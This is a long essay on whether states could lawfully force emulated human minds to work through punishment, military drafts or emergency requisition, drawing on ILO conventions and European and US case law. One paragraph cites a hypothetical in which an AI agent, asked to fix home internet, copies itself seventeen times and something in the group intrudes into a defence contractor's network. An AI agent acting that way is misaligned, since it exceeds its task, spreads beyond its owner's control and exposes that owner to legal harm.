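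Luke Davies, in the Uehiro Centre's *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, argued that a thousand years of simulated hard labour would be torture. It would do no physical harm, but he expected the psychological damage to be real and severe. He admitted he had no principle for telling harsh punishment from torture, and said he would change his mind if people turned out to cope with such sentences. Sandberg, who was working on the subject with Roache, replied underneath that Davies and the press had misrepresented their views. He thought people adapt to hardship better than we expect. He also considered rehabilitation and keeping dangerous people away from the public more plausible reasons for punishment than retribution, and noted that extra suffering helps with neither.

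Wallace's reply seems the strongest, because it doesn't depend on how an emulated mind would bear a thousand years. A legal system that refuses to whip a murderer to match his cruelty has no obvious reason to match it by computer instead. But Roache's imaginary sentence has one advantage over the prison technician's setting, because a judge would have to state the thousand years in court and an appeal court could overturn it. The accountant's 500 years would not appear in any court document.

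### How many prisoners are there?

These calculations assume that someone can count the copies. Suppose the prison runs a thousand copies of an accountant in identical simulated offices with identical work, so that they all think the same thoughts at the same time. Its lawyers might argue that the copies are a single mind running on a lot of hardware, and that the state is punishing it only once.

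In a paper on duplicated brains, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have one experience between them or two. If they had only one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world and so would be harmless, which Bostrom finds implausible. He adds that if the universe is infinite, as he thinks quite likely, every possible brain state already exists somewhere, so on the one-experience view nobody could ever cause pain. He concludes that there must be two experiences. He leaves open whether there would also be two *persons*, but for a prisoner the experiences matter more, because a thousand copies of a convicted accountant would live through a thousand sentences even if they were always in exactly the same state.

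Working copies would rarely stay identical, because the prison would want them to do different work. The problem is more likely to arise by accident, for example if a careful host runs one prisoner on two machines so that he carries on if one fails. The host would see this as routine engineering, but it may be imprisoning a second man and discarding his work.

Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wire that runs a mind, and splits every wire lengthwise in stages. He first draws an imaginary line down the middle of each wire, which changes nothing. He then slides a thin sheet of insulation along the line, and finally pulls the halves apart. He argues that the second mind appears when the insulation goes in, because each half could then respond to its own input without the other. By this test, the careful host has two prisoners if the two machines could diverge, even if they never do.

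The test gives no clear answer when the insulation leaks and signals sometimes cross between the halves. Bostrom sees no sharp point at which one mind becomes two, and he is willing to speak of fractions, such as 0.85 of a mind. A prison inspector needs a whole number, so a workable law would probably have to count every process that could continue on its own as one person. It would sometimes count too many, which is the safer mistake if the number determines how many people the prison must give computing time and eventually release.

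The theft from the tax office poses a different counting problem, because the court has to know which copy did it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) discusses the same problem for artificial agents that are not emulations. In its example, set in 2030, a householder lets an AI agent fix his slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other systems. Three months later the FBI arrives, because something in the group has been using a defence contractor's network. The householder can't tell which agent was responsible, or whether the original and its copies are eighteen agents or one.

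Arbel and colleagues say the law must both connect each AI agent's actions to a human who can answer for them and sort the agents themselves into stable units with coherent goals. They want this sorting because a sanction deters only if it falls on the agent that misbehaved. They propose a kind of company that AI agents would run and humans would own. Its actions would count in law only if they carried its digital certificate.

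A certificate for each copy would help the prison's investigators, but sorting copies by their goals would be dangerous for emulated people. A dozen accountants who share a past and want the same things might look like a single agent, and punishing all of them might well deter theft, but eleven of them are innocent. Arbel and colleagues can accept a rough grouping because their argument is about incentives and doesn't depend on whether an AI can feel anything, whereas the emulated accountants can feel.

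The evidence against the twelfth copy would consist mainly of computer records, since all the copies have the same handwriting, voice and habits. The prison would hold those records, and it has an interest in who gets the extra years. If an independent examiner can't establish which copy took the money, a court should acquit them all of the theft. They would still serve the rest of their sentences for the fraud.

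## Could a state draft emulations and put them to work?

Under the prison-labour exception, a state has to convict someone before it can make them work, but it can conscript people who have done nothing wrong. Once the legislature passes a law defining who must serve, everyone who fits the definition owes service. For a government that wanted a lot of emulated labour, this would be much quicker than trying each emulation separately.

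How much labour a state could get by drafting emulations depends on what counts as military work. Convention No. 29 exempts conscripts' work only if it is "of a purely military character". Delegates added those words in 1930 because colonial governments had been using conscription to get labourers.

### Conscripts with shovels

From 1926, officials in French West Africa divided each year's conscripts into two groups. One group joined the army, and the other, known as the *deuxième portion du contingent* (second portion of the contingent), had to dig irrigation canals and build railways. These men were liable for military service, so the administration could present their labour as a form of it.

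The ILO's 2007 survey records that the delegates discussed such schemes at length. They agreed to leave compulsory military service outside the Convention because a country may need to defend itself. That reason does not apply to building a railway, and an unconditional exemption would have let governments keep using conscripts for public works.

The Committee of Experts accepts a few kinds of non-military work. Conscripts can be called on to help in an emergency, like other citizens. Engineering units may build roads and bridges as part of their training. A conscientious objector may do civilian service, which the Committee regards as a privilege the state grants to individuals who ask for it.

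However, giving every conscript a choice between the army and a farm does not exempt the farm work, because both options are compulsory and only military service is exempt. The Committee looks at how many people choose the civilian option, and under what conditions, to judge whether a government is accommodating conscientious objectors or using conscription to get farm workers. Convention No. 105's ban on forced labour for economic development supports the same conclusion.

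The ICCPR and the ECHR use looser wording, "any service of a military character", so a government could argue that a man who wears a uniform and obeys a sergeant is performing military service even while he picks fruit. This seems wrong, because "character" should describe what he does as well as who gives the orders. But the argument is at least possible under those treaties, whereas Convention No. 29 was written to exclude it.

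### Eighteen months in Eritrea

Eritrea is an example of a government ignoring the limit. Its law caps national service at eighteen months, but the UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2025) says that service is open-ended in practice, with six months of military training followed by a military or civilian post. Eritrea ratified Convention No. 29 in 2000, according to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child (2025), so the Convention's limits bind it.

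Much of the work has little to do with defence. The International Trade Union Confederation's *2012 Annual Survey of Violations of Trade Union Rights* reported that the government used conscripts as cheap labour in the civil service, on development projects and in the ruling party's farms and businesses. Some worked on projects that personally benefited civilian and military leaders. Others worked in gold mines, where western companies subcontracted tasks such as construction and transport to government-owned firms.

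In 2016 a United Nations Commission of Inquiry found reasonable grounds to believe that Eritrean officials had committed the crime of enslavement through national service. It concluded that officials exercised powers of ownership over conscripts and that the programme mainly served economic development, state-backed businesses and control of the population. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Eritrea 2025* also says that indefinite service "sometimes amounted to slavery". The treaties' military exceptions do not apply to slavery, so an emulated conscript whose army treated him as property could also complain of enslavement, even if his work was purely military.

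Three Eritreans sued the Canadian company Nevsun in Canada, saying that they were conscripts whom subcontractors had forced to work at the Bisha mine, in which Nevsun held a majority stake. In *Nevsun Resources v. Araya* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed the lawsuit to proceed. By five votes to four, it refused to strike out their claims under customary international law, which included forced labour and slavery. The court did not decide whether the allegations were true, and the parties settled later that year. A company that rented emulated conscripts from a foreign government could face a similar lawsuit at home.

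The ILO has had less success with the Eritrean government itself. The European Union's *ILC114* (2026), a statement to the ILO's June conference, reports that the Committee of Experts' latest review found no progress in law or practice after more than twenty years of requests. Conscripts reportedly still do construction, reforestation and soil conservation for meagre pay, and some have served for over two decades. The government blames security threats, drought, Covid-19 and regional conflicts. The European Union replied that the Convention strictly defines when a state may compel labour. It asked Eritrea to confine conscripts to military training, purely military work and exceptional situations, and to make civil service posts voluntary.

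Eritrea has kept conscripts for twenty years without repealing its eighteen-month cap on service. A legal limit would not protect an emulated conscript either, unless someone outside the army could make the army release him.

### The American draft

The United States has not ratified Convention No. 29, so an emulation facing an American draft would have to rely mainly on the Thirteenth Amendment. Its chances would be poor. In the *Selective Draft Law Cases* (1918), men who had refused to register for the First World War draft argued that it was involuntary servitude, and the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected their argument.

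The government's best argument was that the Amendment took its wording from the Northwest Ordinance, and the Northwest Territory had required military service while that Ordinance was in force. The people who lived under that wording evidently did not think it prohibited conscription.

Chief Justice Edward White relied more on what citizens owe the state. He wrote that a just government has duties to the citizen, and that in return the citizen must serve "in case of need". He dealt with the Thirteenth Amendment in one sentence, which the Constitutional Law Reporter (2016) quotes in part. White could not see how a citizen's "supreme and noble duty" to defend the nation, in a war that Congress had declared, could be involuntary servitude, and he thought that stating the claim was enough to refute it.

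Waxman (2022), in *Remembering the Selective Draft Law Cases*, calls the opinion "rambling, barely-coherent" and attributes much of this to the war. American troops were already fighting in Europe, and the government was preparing to send hundreds of thousands more. When a lawyer suggested at the hearing that the American people had not approved the war, Chief Justice White called this "a very unpatriotic statement". A court hearing an emulation's case during a war would be under similar pressure.

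The ruling does not define military work. The 1917 draft law exempted members of pacifist sects from combat but still required them to perform non-combatant service, as defined by the president. An army that drafted emulations to write code could therefore argue that some draftees have always served outside combat. The emulation's lawyer would answer that White's reasoning covers national defence and does not support drafting someone to improve the tax system. She could also cite Convention No. 105, which the United States has ratified.

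The United States has not drafted anyone since 1973, and a new draft would need an act of Congress. Men must still register, however. According to the Selective Service System's *Annual Report to the Congress of the United States* (2026), 14.9 million men aged 18 to 25 were registered at the end of 2025, or 78.7 per cent of those eligible. In December 2025 Congress ordered the agency to start registering men automatically a year later, using federal data. The agency sent a draft regulation to the White House in March 2026 and withdrew it on 23 July without explanation. According to El Cronista's *Automatic draft registration is set to start next month*, it has not submitted a replacement. Automatic registration is still due to start on 18 December 2026, but for now men must register themselves.

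The agency's planning includes jobs that emulations might fill. Hasbrouck (2026), in *Selective Service Withdraws Proposed Rules for ‘Automatic’ Draft Registration*, reports that an exercise in January prioritised a "special-skills" draft of men and women up to age 45. The occupations he lists include cyber security specialists, network technicians, logistics specialists and linguists, and an emulation could do most of those jobs without a body. Hasbrouck campaigns against the draft and once went to prison for organising resistance to it, so he is not a neutral observer.

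### When is software military?

Suppose a programmer dies at 22 after arranging for researchers to scan his brain. His emulation runs on a server in Virginia, and the law treats him as a person. A war begins, Congress authorises a draft that covers emulations, and the army calls him up. Nobody has drafted an emulation before, so the rest of this section is an argument about how existing rules would apply to him.

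Under Convention No. 29, his uniform would not be enough to make his work purely military. The table shows which work would plausibly count as purely military, and which would not, in a country that has ratified the convention.

| Kind of work | Probably purely military | Probably not |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Defending an army network during a war | Rewriting the tax office's database |
| Intelligence | Translating intercepted enemy orders | Searching citizens' messages for benefit fraud |
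| Logistics | Scheduling ammunition deliveries to a front | Running the country's commercial ports |
| Weapons design | Improving a missile in an army laboratory | Designing products for an arms company to export |

Weapons design is the hardest case. The army's lawyer would say that designing a missile is clearly military work. The programmer could reply that civilians in private firms usually design missiles, so the army is using conscription to avoid paying engineers. On balance the army should win if the weapon is for its own use, because the Convention's test is the character of the work, and it does not require that civilians be unable to do it. The army would no longer have a good argument once a manufacturer started selling the design abroad.

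Software also causes a problem that roads did not. If the programmer writes a tool to protect army computers, the government can give it to every bank and hospital in the country at almost no cost, even though his work was military when he did it. A single release seems harmless, like letting civilians drive over a bridge that army engineers built. But if ministries start sending the army lists of software they want, he is doing public works again. A court would need to see who asked for the program and why, and the army would probably say that this was secret.

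The allowance for training could be worse. Engineering units are allowed to build bridges while they learn, so the army could have emulated recruits build a national payments system as an exercise. An ordinary recruit eventually finishes training, but the army could keep an emulated one in training indefinitely by restoring him to his first day after each project. A sensible court would reject this, because training that the army deliberately erases doesn't prepare anyone for war.

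### Sending a copy to the army

The army may want to copy the programmer after he reports for duty. That raises the same problem as punishing a prisoner twice. If each copy is the man named in the draft notice, then that man has already reported, and the copies owe no further service.

Conscription is easier to extend to copies than punishment is. A conviction concerns one past act, but a draft law applies to anyone who fits its description, so the army can send a separate notice to each of a thousand copies. Copies that already exist might have little basis for contesting their notices.

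Like the prison, the state would still need authority to make the copies, because the power to conscript someone doesn't include the power to copy them. Legislators could try to add that power. The state would then be creating people in order to compel their service, and a court would have to ask whether this was still conscription or had become a form of ownership.

A drafted emulation might also use copying to avoid service. During the American Civil War, men drafted by the Union could hire substitutes. The programmer could copy himself and send the copy to the army. But a substitute has to consent, and the copy would wake up in the barracks remembering that he had agreed to send somebody else and stay at home. That is not consent to go, even if the programmer thought the arrangement fair because he was imposing the duty on himself.

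Each copy should have his own hearing, because a copy who has lived apart for five years may have children or new religious beliefs that the others lack. Under the 1917 law, local boards considered individual claims for exemption. Copies would also complicate a draft lottery. The Vietnam-era lotteries drew birthdays, so a similar draw would call up every copy of the same man at once.

### Is a copy a citizen?

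The Fourteenth Amendment grants citizenship to people "born or naturalized in the United States". The programmer was born in Ohio, but his copy came into existence on a server and has not been naturalised. The copy has a reasonable claim to keep the programmer's citizenship if he continues the programmer's life, but he may be stateless if he is a new person.

An emulated man could not escape registration just by proving that he isn't a citizen. The current statute, which Counsel Stack's *Registration* reproduces, applies to every male citizen aged 18 to 26 and to "every other male person residing in the United States". The Selective Service System says that even undocumented immigrants must register. His lawyer would have more room to argue that software isn't male, or that it doesn't reside where its server is. A court that had accepted him as a person would probably not be persuaded, since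 he thinks of himself as a man and has to run somewhere.

Citizenship would matter more to the justification for drafting him. White's opinion rests on an exchange between a government and its citizens. A state that drafted copies but refused them the vote, a passport and a right to remain would be demanding service without giving its side of that exchange. Governments have long drafted resident foreigners, so a copy's lack of citizenship would not automatically rule out a draft. But a resident foreigner normally has another country that might take him in, while a stateless copy may have nowhere to go except the army's server.

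### Is a copy too young or too old to fight?

Draft laws have age limits, and treaties restrict the conscription of children. The Optional Protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted in 2000, forbids states from conscripting anyone under 18. ILO Convention No. 182 treats the forced recruitment of children for armed conflict as one of the worst forms of child labour. The US Department of Labor's *Child Labor and Forced Labor Reports* lists compulsory national service or military training before 18 among the abuses children face in Eritrea.

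An emulation's age could run from the birth of the person scanned, from the day of copying, or according to the subjective time he has lived. The choice makes an enormous difference:

- If age runs from birth, the programmer is 22 on the day he starts running. Someone who died at 80 is too old for the draft, although his emulation might have no physical frailty.
- If age runs from copying, every new copy is a newborn and the state may not conscript him for eighteen years.
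- If age follows subjective time, the programmer passes 26 after about a month at fifty times ordinary speed.

Counting a copy's age from the day of copying isn't a convincing reading of the treaties, though it would protect copies very well. The treaties protect children because children are immature and easy to frighten or manipulate, but a copy of an adult has an adult's memory and judgement on his first day. He may need protection from being copied at all, but treating him as a child is the wrong way to provide it.

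A minimum draft age based on birth dates would not be strict enough to protect emulations of real children. Suppose researchers scan a girl who dies at 12 and wait six years before running the emulation. By her birth certificate she would be 18, but she would have the mind of a 12-year-old. Counting subjective time instead would solve that problem, but an army could then run her at fifty times normal speed and age her from 12 to 18 in about 44 days. Whether she would be an adult depends on whether the emulation modelled the growth of her brain and whether anyone gave her a childhood.

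The cautious approach is to require a recruit to be at least 18 by both birth date and subjective time. That stops an army from storing children until they become eligible, and from rushing them through adolescence. But the army could still abuse the upper age limit by repeatedly restarting the programmer from a file saved at 22, so that he was of draft age in every war.

### Seventy-five years in the army

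An emulation running at fifty times the speed of a biological brain would experience 18 × 50 = 900 subjective months, or 75 years, in eighteen calendar months. The programmer would enter the army with 22 years of memories and leave with 97. If the army paid him by the calendar month, he would wait more than four subjective years for each payment.

That would be over three times as long as the two decades some Eritreans have served. Eritrean families can see that the law has been broken, because they can count the years beyond the legal term. The programmer's army, however, would release him on the promised date, and its annual report would show full compliance with an eighteen-month limit.

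The army could have a military reason for running conscripts fast. An enemy that ran its emulated planners at fifty times ordinary speed could do a full day's planning in about half an hour. But this justifies the speed only while the war requires it, and it doesn't justify keeping each conscript for a lifetime. If eighteen months means eighteen months of the conscript's life, the programmer could serve at fifty times speed and go home after about eleven calendar days.

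Convention No. 29 sets no maximum term for military service, whether measured in calendar time or in the time an emulation experiences. But the European Union has asked Eritrea to ensure that the duration and conditions of conscripts' work "respond specifically to the exigencies of the situation". An emulation's lawyer could use that standard to challenge a term such as seventy-five years of network maintenance, which would be hard to defend as a response to a specific situation.

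### The recruit who does not object

Many armies excuse people whose conscience forbids them to fight. In the United States, a conscientious objector must oppose war in any form, on moral or religious grounds. If a draft returned, the Selective Service System would assign objectors to civilian work that serves the national interest. The programmer would qualify if he were a pacifist, but not if he objected only to being copied, because that is an objection to how the army treats him rather than to war.

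European supervisory bodies have also limited how burdensome the civilian alternative to military service may be. A decision reproduced on co-guide.info found 24 months of civilian service excessive where military service lasted 12. Armies could get around this limit with emulations by running soldiers at ordinary speed and objectors at fifty times that speed. Both would serve twelve calendar months, but the objectors would experience fifty years of service. To prevent this, the comparison has to use subjective time.

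A government could respect every conscientious objection and still get the army it wanted by copying recruits. If it called up a hundred emulated people and 99 refused to fight, it could excuse all 99 and replace them with copies of the one who did not refuse.

If the willing recruit understands the plan and agrees to it, the government may not need the military exception, because he and his copies are arguably volunteers. But volunteers have rights that conscripts lack. The Committee of Experts says a state may not use the exception to stop career soldiers from leaving in peacetime after reasonable notice. Every copy would therefore need a real way to resign, including another computer to run on. At fifty times speed, he would experience even one calendar month's notice as more than four years.

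The larger loss would be political checks on war. Waxman observes that people would now widely regard a return to the draft as one such check, presumably because war would directly affect more families. Mass refusal is another, since a government can't easily fight without soldiers. A government with one willing recruit and enough hardware to run copies would face neither check. The law on conscientious objection doesn't address this, because it protects each person's conscience and has never had to protect the effect of many people refusing together.

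Some soldiers become conscientious objectors only after seeing battle. If the programmer did, the army could grant his request, switch him off and start again from a file saved the day before the fighting. The new copy would serve willingly because he would not remember what had changed his mind. Deleting the objector would punish him for his belief, and editing the belief out of him would be worse. Article 18 of the ICCPR forbids coercion that impairs a person's freedom to hold a belief, and a state may not suspend it even in an emergency.

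Restarting the earlier file is harder to condemn under existing law if the army lets the objector go on living elsewhere. One copy's objection doesn't bind another, and the new copy might honestly reach a different view. But he can't decide properly while the army conceals the best evidence of what he will later think. Before asking him to fight, the army should have to tell him that another copy of him fought and then refused to fight again, and let him speak to that copy.

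## Could a state compel emulations to work in an emergency?

When a river floods, officials may order everyone nearby to fill sandbags, and hardly anyone calls that forced labour. The treaties that ban forced labour also exempt emergency work, so a state using this exception needs only an emergency, not a conviction or a conscription law. Governments usually decide when an emergency exists.

### Fires, floods and locusts

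Article 2(2)(d) of the ILO's Convention No. 29 exempts "any work or service exacted in cases of emergency". It lists war, fire, flood, famine, earthquake, violent epidemics among people or animals, and invasions by animals, insects or plant pests. It also covers anything else that would endanger the survival or "well-being" of all or part of the population.

Those closing words could cover almost anything a government dislikes, since strikes and falling exports also affect people's well-being. The Committee of Experts therefore interprets them in light of the list. According to the ILO's 2007 survey, the exception is for sudden, unforeseen events that require instant countermeasures. Even in a war or an earthquake, the state may compel only the work strictly needed to counter an imminent danger, and only while the danger lasts. Legislation should make these limits clear, and unless the power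 expires automatically, the government should end it by a formal public decision.

Several governments have gone well beyond this. Turkey's constitution let the state declare an emergency because of a serious economic crisis and demand services from citizens while it lasted. A 1963 law in Côte d'Ivoire allowed the government to requisition people to promote economic and social development. The government said it used the law only in exceptional circumstances, but the Committee found that the circumstances in the implementing decree were not emergencies. Sri Lanka declared an emergency in 1989, and the Committee was still commenting on the president's powers under it in 2006.

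### Jury service and village ditches

Convention No. 29 also exempts the "normal civic obligations" of citizens and "minor communal services". The first exception covers duties such as sitting on a jury or helping a person in danger. The Committee does not let governments apply it to public works or national development service, because other parts of the Convention cover those.

The exception for communal services covers small jobs that a community does for itself, such as clearing silt from a local irrigation channel, looking after a cemetery or keeping watch at night. The community or its direct representatives must have the right to be consulted about whether the work is necessary. The Committee questioned a Turkish law that made villagers build roads to neighbouring villages and the seat of government, because such roads serve more than one village. It also expects communal work to take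 far less time than the sixty days a year the Convention once allowed for public works.

Under this exception, emulations sharing a server could plausibly owe each other a few hours of maintenance, but they could not owe the finance ministry a new database. The civic exception is more promising for a government, but it applies to "citizens of a fully self-governing country". A state that refused citizenship to copies would therefore struggle to argue that they owed it civic duties.

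### A dentist in the far north

European cases show how far judges will let a state go when it badly needs a particular skill. In the 1950s Norway could not find enough dentists for its northern provinces. Oslo had one dentist for every 650 people, while Finnmark had one for every 13,000, according to the journal note *European Commission on Human Rights* (2009). A 1956 law let the government send newly qualified dentists to vacant public posts for up to two years.

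One of them, Iversen, had paid for his own studies in Germany and had never promised to serve. The government sent him to Moskenes, in the north, for a year. He started in January 1960 but left in May, and a court fined him 2,000 kroner for leaving. Norway's Supreme Court upheld the conviction by three votes to two. The majority thought it obvious that short, well-paid work in a man's own profession, straight after his training, did not violate his human rights.

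Iversen complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which at the time screened cases for the European Court. In *Iversen v. Norway* (1963), a majority of the Commission rejected his complaint, but for differing reasons. Some members thought the posting was not forced labour. Two considered it service in an emergency that threatened the community's well-being, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 4 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025).

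The two members' view is hard to reconcile with the Committee of Experts' reading of Convention No. 29, because Norway had known about its shortage for years and nothing sudden had happened. If unfilled jobs count as an emergency, so does a shortage of programmers, and that emergency could last for as long as the state found programmers expensive.

The Commission had a stronger basis for its decision in a German case of 1984, in which the holder of shooting rights had to help gas fox-holes during a campaign against an epidemic. It accepted this as either emergency service or a normal civic duty. In *Steindel v. Germany* (2010), the European Court rejected a complaint from a doctor required to take part in an out-of-hours emergency service. It found that the work was paid, was part of his profession and was based on professional and civic solidarity, and that the burden was not disproportionate.

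Those factors would also have supported many requisitions of health workers during the COVID-19 pandemic. France's emergency health law of March 2020 allowed the prime minister to requisition any person needed to fight the epidemic. The Convention lists epidemics as emergencies, and a doctor on a hospital ward is plainly countering one. But the pandemic lasted for years, and the Committee's test covers a wave of infections that overwhelms the wards, but not a permanent shortage of nurses. An emulated doctor could read scans and advise patients by video, so a health ministry might want to requisition her both during a wave and to relieve a permanent staff shortage.

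In *Karlheinz Schmidt v. Germany* (1994), the Court considered a Baden-Württemberg law that required men, but not women, to serve in the fire brigade or pay a levy. The Court accepted compulsory fire service as a normal civic obligation. But in practice there were enough volunteers that no man had to serve, and the levy had become the only real duty. The Court found that charging it only to men was discrimination. Baden-Württemberg and two other German states with similar rules then stopped collecting it, according to the Committee of Ministers' *Resolution DH (96) 100* (1996).

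Schmidt's case matters for emulations because an exempt duty can still be unlawful if the state chooses people unfairly. A government that called up emulated engineers but not biological ones would need a good reason. Speed might be one if the work required it, but saving money on wages would not.

### Six days on the roads of Florida

The Thirteenth Amendment has no emergency exception. An American government that wanted to compel work during a flood would have to argue that people owe the state that work, as they owe it jury service.

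A state's best precedent for compelling emulations to work in an emergency is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Butler v. Perry* (1916), though the case did not involve an emergency. It concerned a Florida law that required able-bodied men aged 21 to 44 to work on their county's roads and bridges for six ten-hour days a year, send a substitute, or pay three dollars. Butler did none of these, and a county judge sentenced him to thirty days in jail.

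The Court ruled against him unanimously. Justice James McReynolds traced the duty back to medieval England, where free men had to help repair bridges. He found that the Northwest Territory had made men work on its highways in 1792, although its governing ordinance banned involuntary servitude in nearly the same words as the Amendment, and that 27 American states still had such laws in 1889. He conceded that the system had not produced great roads, but concluded that the Amendment was aimed at labour "akin to African slavery" and did not cover duties that individuals owe to the state.

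A state that can make people mend roads in an ordinary year can surely make them mend a levee in a flood. A government lawyer could add that the common law may supply further exceptions. The *Thirteenth Amendment* commentary gives the example of sailors. In 1897 the Supreme Court allowed the law to hold them to their contracts because the law had always done so.

*Butler* is a weaker precedent for compelling emulations than it first appears. The Court spoke of a "reasonable" time on roads near a man's home, and Florida asked for sixty hours a year. It is also debatable how far a man was forced to work if he could pay fifty cents a day to avoid it. Most importantly, the Court relied on how old and widespread road duty was. Running copies of an engineer has no such history, so the government would have to persuade a court that the old duty to help one's neighbours now includes it. American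 law has no equivalent of the Committee's rule that emergency work must be strictly necessary, so much would depend on what judges thought reasonable during the emergency.

### Suspending the ban altogether

A state that wants more labour than the emergency exception allows may consider derogating from the ban on forced labour. The ICCPR allows this only during an officially proclaimed emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", and only as far as the emergency strictly requires. The ECHR has a similar rule.

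Derogation gives a state less extra power than it seems to. A government would usually need it only to compel labour that no exception covers, such as keeping ordinary factories running during a national crisis, because the emergency exception already covers work like fighting a flood. Both treaties also require a derogation to be consistent with the state's other international obligations. Convention No. 29 has no derogation clause, so a state that has ratified it remains bound by it. The United States has not ratified it, so it would have more freedom to derogate from the ICCPR's ban.

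No emergency can suspend the bans on slavery and servitude, or the ICCPR's right to recognition as a person, which might be the first right a government is tempted to suspend for emulations. The European Court of Human Rights treats servitude as an aggravated kind of forced labour, and says the main difference is the victims' feeling that their condition is permanent and unlikely to change. Emergency work is supposed to end, so it normally falls well short of servitude.

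### Ten thousand engineers and a ten-day flood

Suppose a river floods a valley for ten days. A state has the file of one emulated engineer who understands dams and drainage. It makes 10,000 copies, runs them at twenty times ordinary speed, and orders them to model the water, plan evacuation routes and work out which gates to open. Any copy who refuses loses contact with his family. No state has done this, so what follows is an argument about how existing rules would apply.

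The flood is over in ten days, but each copy experiences 200 days of compelled work. Together, the copies work for two million subjective days, or almost 5,500 years.

The flood clearly qualifies as an emergency because it is sudden, dangerous and on the Convention's list. Planning an evacuation plainly helps to counter it. The harder questions are how much the state is demanding and from whom.

Running an emulation at twenty times ordinary speed needs a separate justification for each task. An engineer designing a temporary dam could do twenty days' work for each day the water rises, and lives may depend on that. But a copy watching a river gauge that reports every fifteen minutes would experience a five-hour wait for each reading. Ten days of this work would last 200 days for the copy, even though somebody at ordinary speed could do the same job.

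The state would also have little excuse for working the copies to exhaustion. A human engineer may have to stay awake while the river rises, but a copy running 20 times faster can sleep for eight hours while only 24 minutes pass in the valley. The state would also have to justify the number of copies. Ten thousand may be useful for checking ten thousand buildings, but the state can't make that many just because it has the computing capacity to run them.

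Under *Steindel*, the work would pass some of the European Court's tests because it belongs to the engineer's profession and averts an emergency. If the state paid him properly, only the burden would be in doubt. He would have worked Florida's six days by the first evening, and 200 days is a heavy burden.

### Is the state exacting service from anyone?

The emergency exception covers service "exacted" in an emergency. In every historical case, the state exacted it from people who already existed, but with emulations the state would create people in order to make them work.

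The state's lawyer would say this makes no difference, because the Convention doesn't distinguish between workers by where they came from, and each copy exists by the time he starts work. Similarly, a mayor handing out shovels in an emergency wouldn't exclude people who had just moved to the valley.

The copies' lawyer would answer that the emergency exception covers only the work, not the copying that comes first. The engineer does nothing while an operator duplicates his file, so the state isn't exacting a service from him by copying him. The state would need a separate legal power to create people, just as it does when it wants more convicts or soldiers.

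She would also ask why emergency work is exempt at all. The European Court of Human Rights says the exceptions rest on the general interest, social solidarity and what is normal in the ordinary course of affairs. People in a flooded valley help because they are in danger together, and because their neighbours would help them next time. A copy the state has just made has never received anything from the people there, and the flood doesn't threaten him unless the data centre he runs in is in the valley.

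The state could reply that a copy of the engineer remembers growing up in the valley and attending its schools, so he owes the valley what the engineer owes. But then 10,000 copies would have to meet one man's obligation 10,000 times. That is an absurd burden on the engineer if the copies are all him, and if they are new people, it is unclear why they owe anything.

This argument seems strong under the European case law, where solidarity and proportion matter. It is weaker under Convention No. 29, whose wording simply exempts emergency work. A court might also refuse to stop the work while people were drowning. Even a three-day hearing would last 60 days for the copies, so they would probably have to sue for compensation afterwards.

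### Why not copy a volunteer?

Suppose the state asks first, and one emulated engineer agrees to help. With her permission, it could make 10,000 copies of her instead of the unwilling engineer. She would have agreed knowing that every copy would wake up with 200 days of work ahead and be free to stop. Her copies would need the same hardware as the unwilling engineer's and get just as much done, so it would be very hard to argue that the state strictly needed to compel anyone.

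This argument would rarely work for biological people. A town that needs five hundred people with shovels tonight may have only ninety volunteers. With emulations, one volunteer with the right skills may be enough, because that person can be copied.

The emergency exception does not explicitly require a state to look for volunteers. For the forced labour that the Convention tolerated during a transitional period, Article 9 required officials to find first that they could not get voluntary workers by offering the local rate of pay and normal conditions. That rule never applied to emergencies, presumably because there may be no time to recruit. The copies' lawyer would have to rely on the Committee's requirement of strict necessity and use Article 9 to show what it means when there is time to look for volunteers.

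There would usually be time to ask for volunteers. If forecasters predict a flood three days ahead, an emulation running at twenty times human speed has 60 subjective days to consider the request or learn the area's drainage system. A government could also keep a register of people willing to help in a disaster. If it failed to do so, it would be responsible for much of the need to compel anyone.

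The state's best answer is that a volunteer may not know enough. Perhaps only one engineer understands the gates of an old dam, and he refuses to help. Necessity might then justify compelling him to explain how they work, which could take an afternoon. After that, copies of the volunteer could operate the gates, so the state would have no case for compelling 10,000 copies of the engineer to work for 200 days.

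Another argument for compulsion is that it is fairer than relying on volunteers, because it spreads a burden across the community instead of putting it all on generous people. That is a good reason to make everyone in a town take a turn on the levee. But it doesn't support copying one unwilling engineer 10,000 times and forcing the copies to work, because that doesn't spread the burden across the community either.

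Relying on volunteers has its own risks. For every later flood, the state could restart the engineer from the moment she said yes, as with the woman who agreed to a week of data entry. To ask her properly, the state would have to tell her how many times she has already served, how her earlier copies felt about it, and what happened to them.

### When the water goes down

The Committee says that emergency labour must stop when the emergency does. The villager can then go home. The copies can stop working too, but they have no home or job to return to, because the original engineer already has both.

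Deleting the copies would take few resources, but if the law treats each copy as a person, the state would be killing 10,000 people because it had finished with them. No emergency exception addresses that. Storing them switched off would be less final, since the state could start them again, but keeping them in storage until the next flood would be treating them as equipment.

A plan to delete the copies could make even the flood work unlawful. Unlike someone who expects to go home in ten days, a copy who knows that the state will delete him when the flood recedes is under orders for his entire life and can do nothing to change that. This comes close to the European Court's description of servitude, although the Court was thinking of people held for years in households and shops. If judges accepted the comparison, neither the emergency exception nor a derogation would help the state.

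The transitional rules of Convention No. 29 no longer apply, but they suggest how a state might end the work decently. Each worker had to receive the going rate of pay personally, and the authorities had to support workers disabled by the work and pay for journeys to and from the workplace. For the copies, the equivalent would be 200 days' wages each, treatment for any lasting distress, and a place to run at ordinary speed.

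It is harder to say how long the state should keep paying for that place. Running it would take about a twentieth of the processing power that the copies used during the flood, but just as much memory. The state could fairly expect the copies to support themselves eventually, but this might take a while because 10,000 engineers with identical qualifications would all be looking for work in the same week. Since the state chose to create them, it seems right for it to bear the cost until then.

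These costs would also affect how many copies a government chose to make. If it had to pay two million days' wages and then house 10,000 people, it might find that fifty copies were enough. If it could delete the copies on the eleventh day, it would have less reason to limit their number.

### Economic rivalry

Now suppose that instead of a flood, the country faces a rival that is using a million emulated engineers to take over one export market after another. The government declares an economic emergency and orders its own emulations to design cheaper products.

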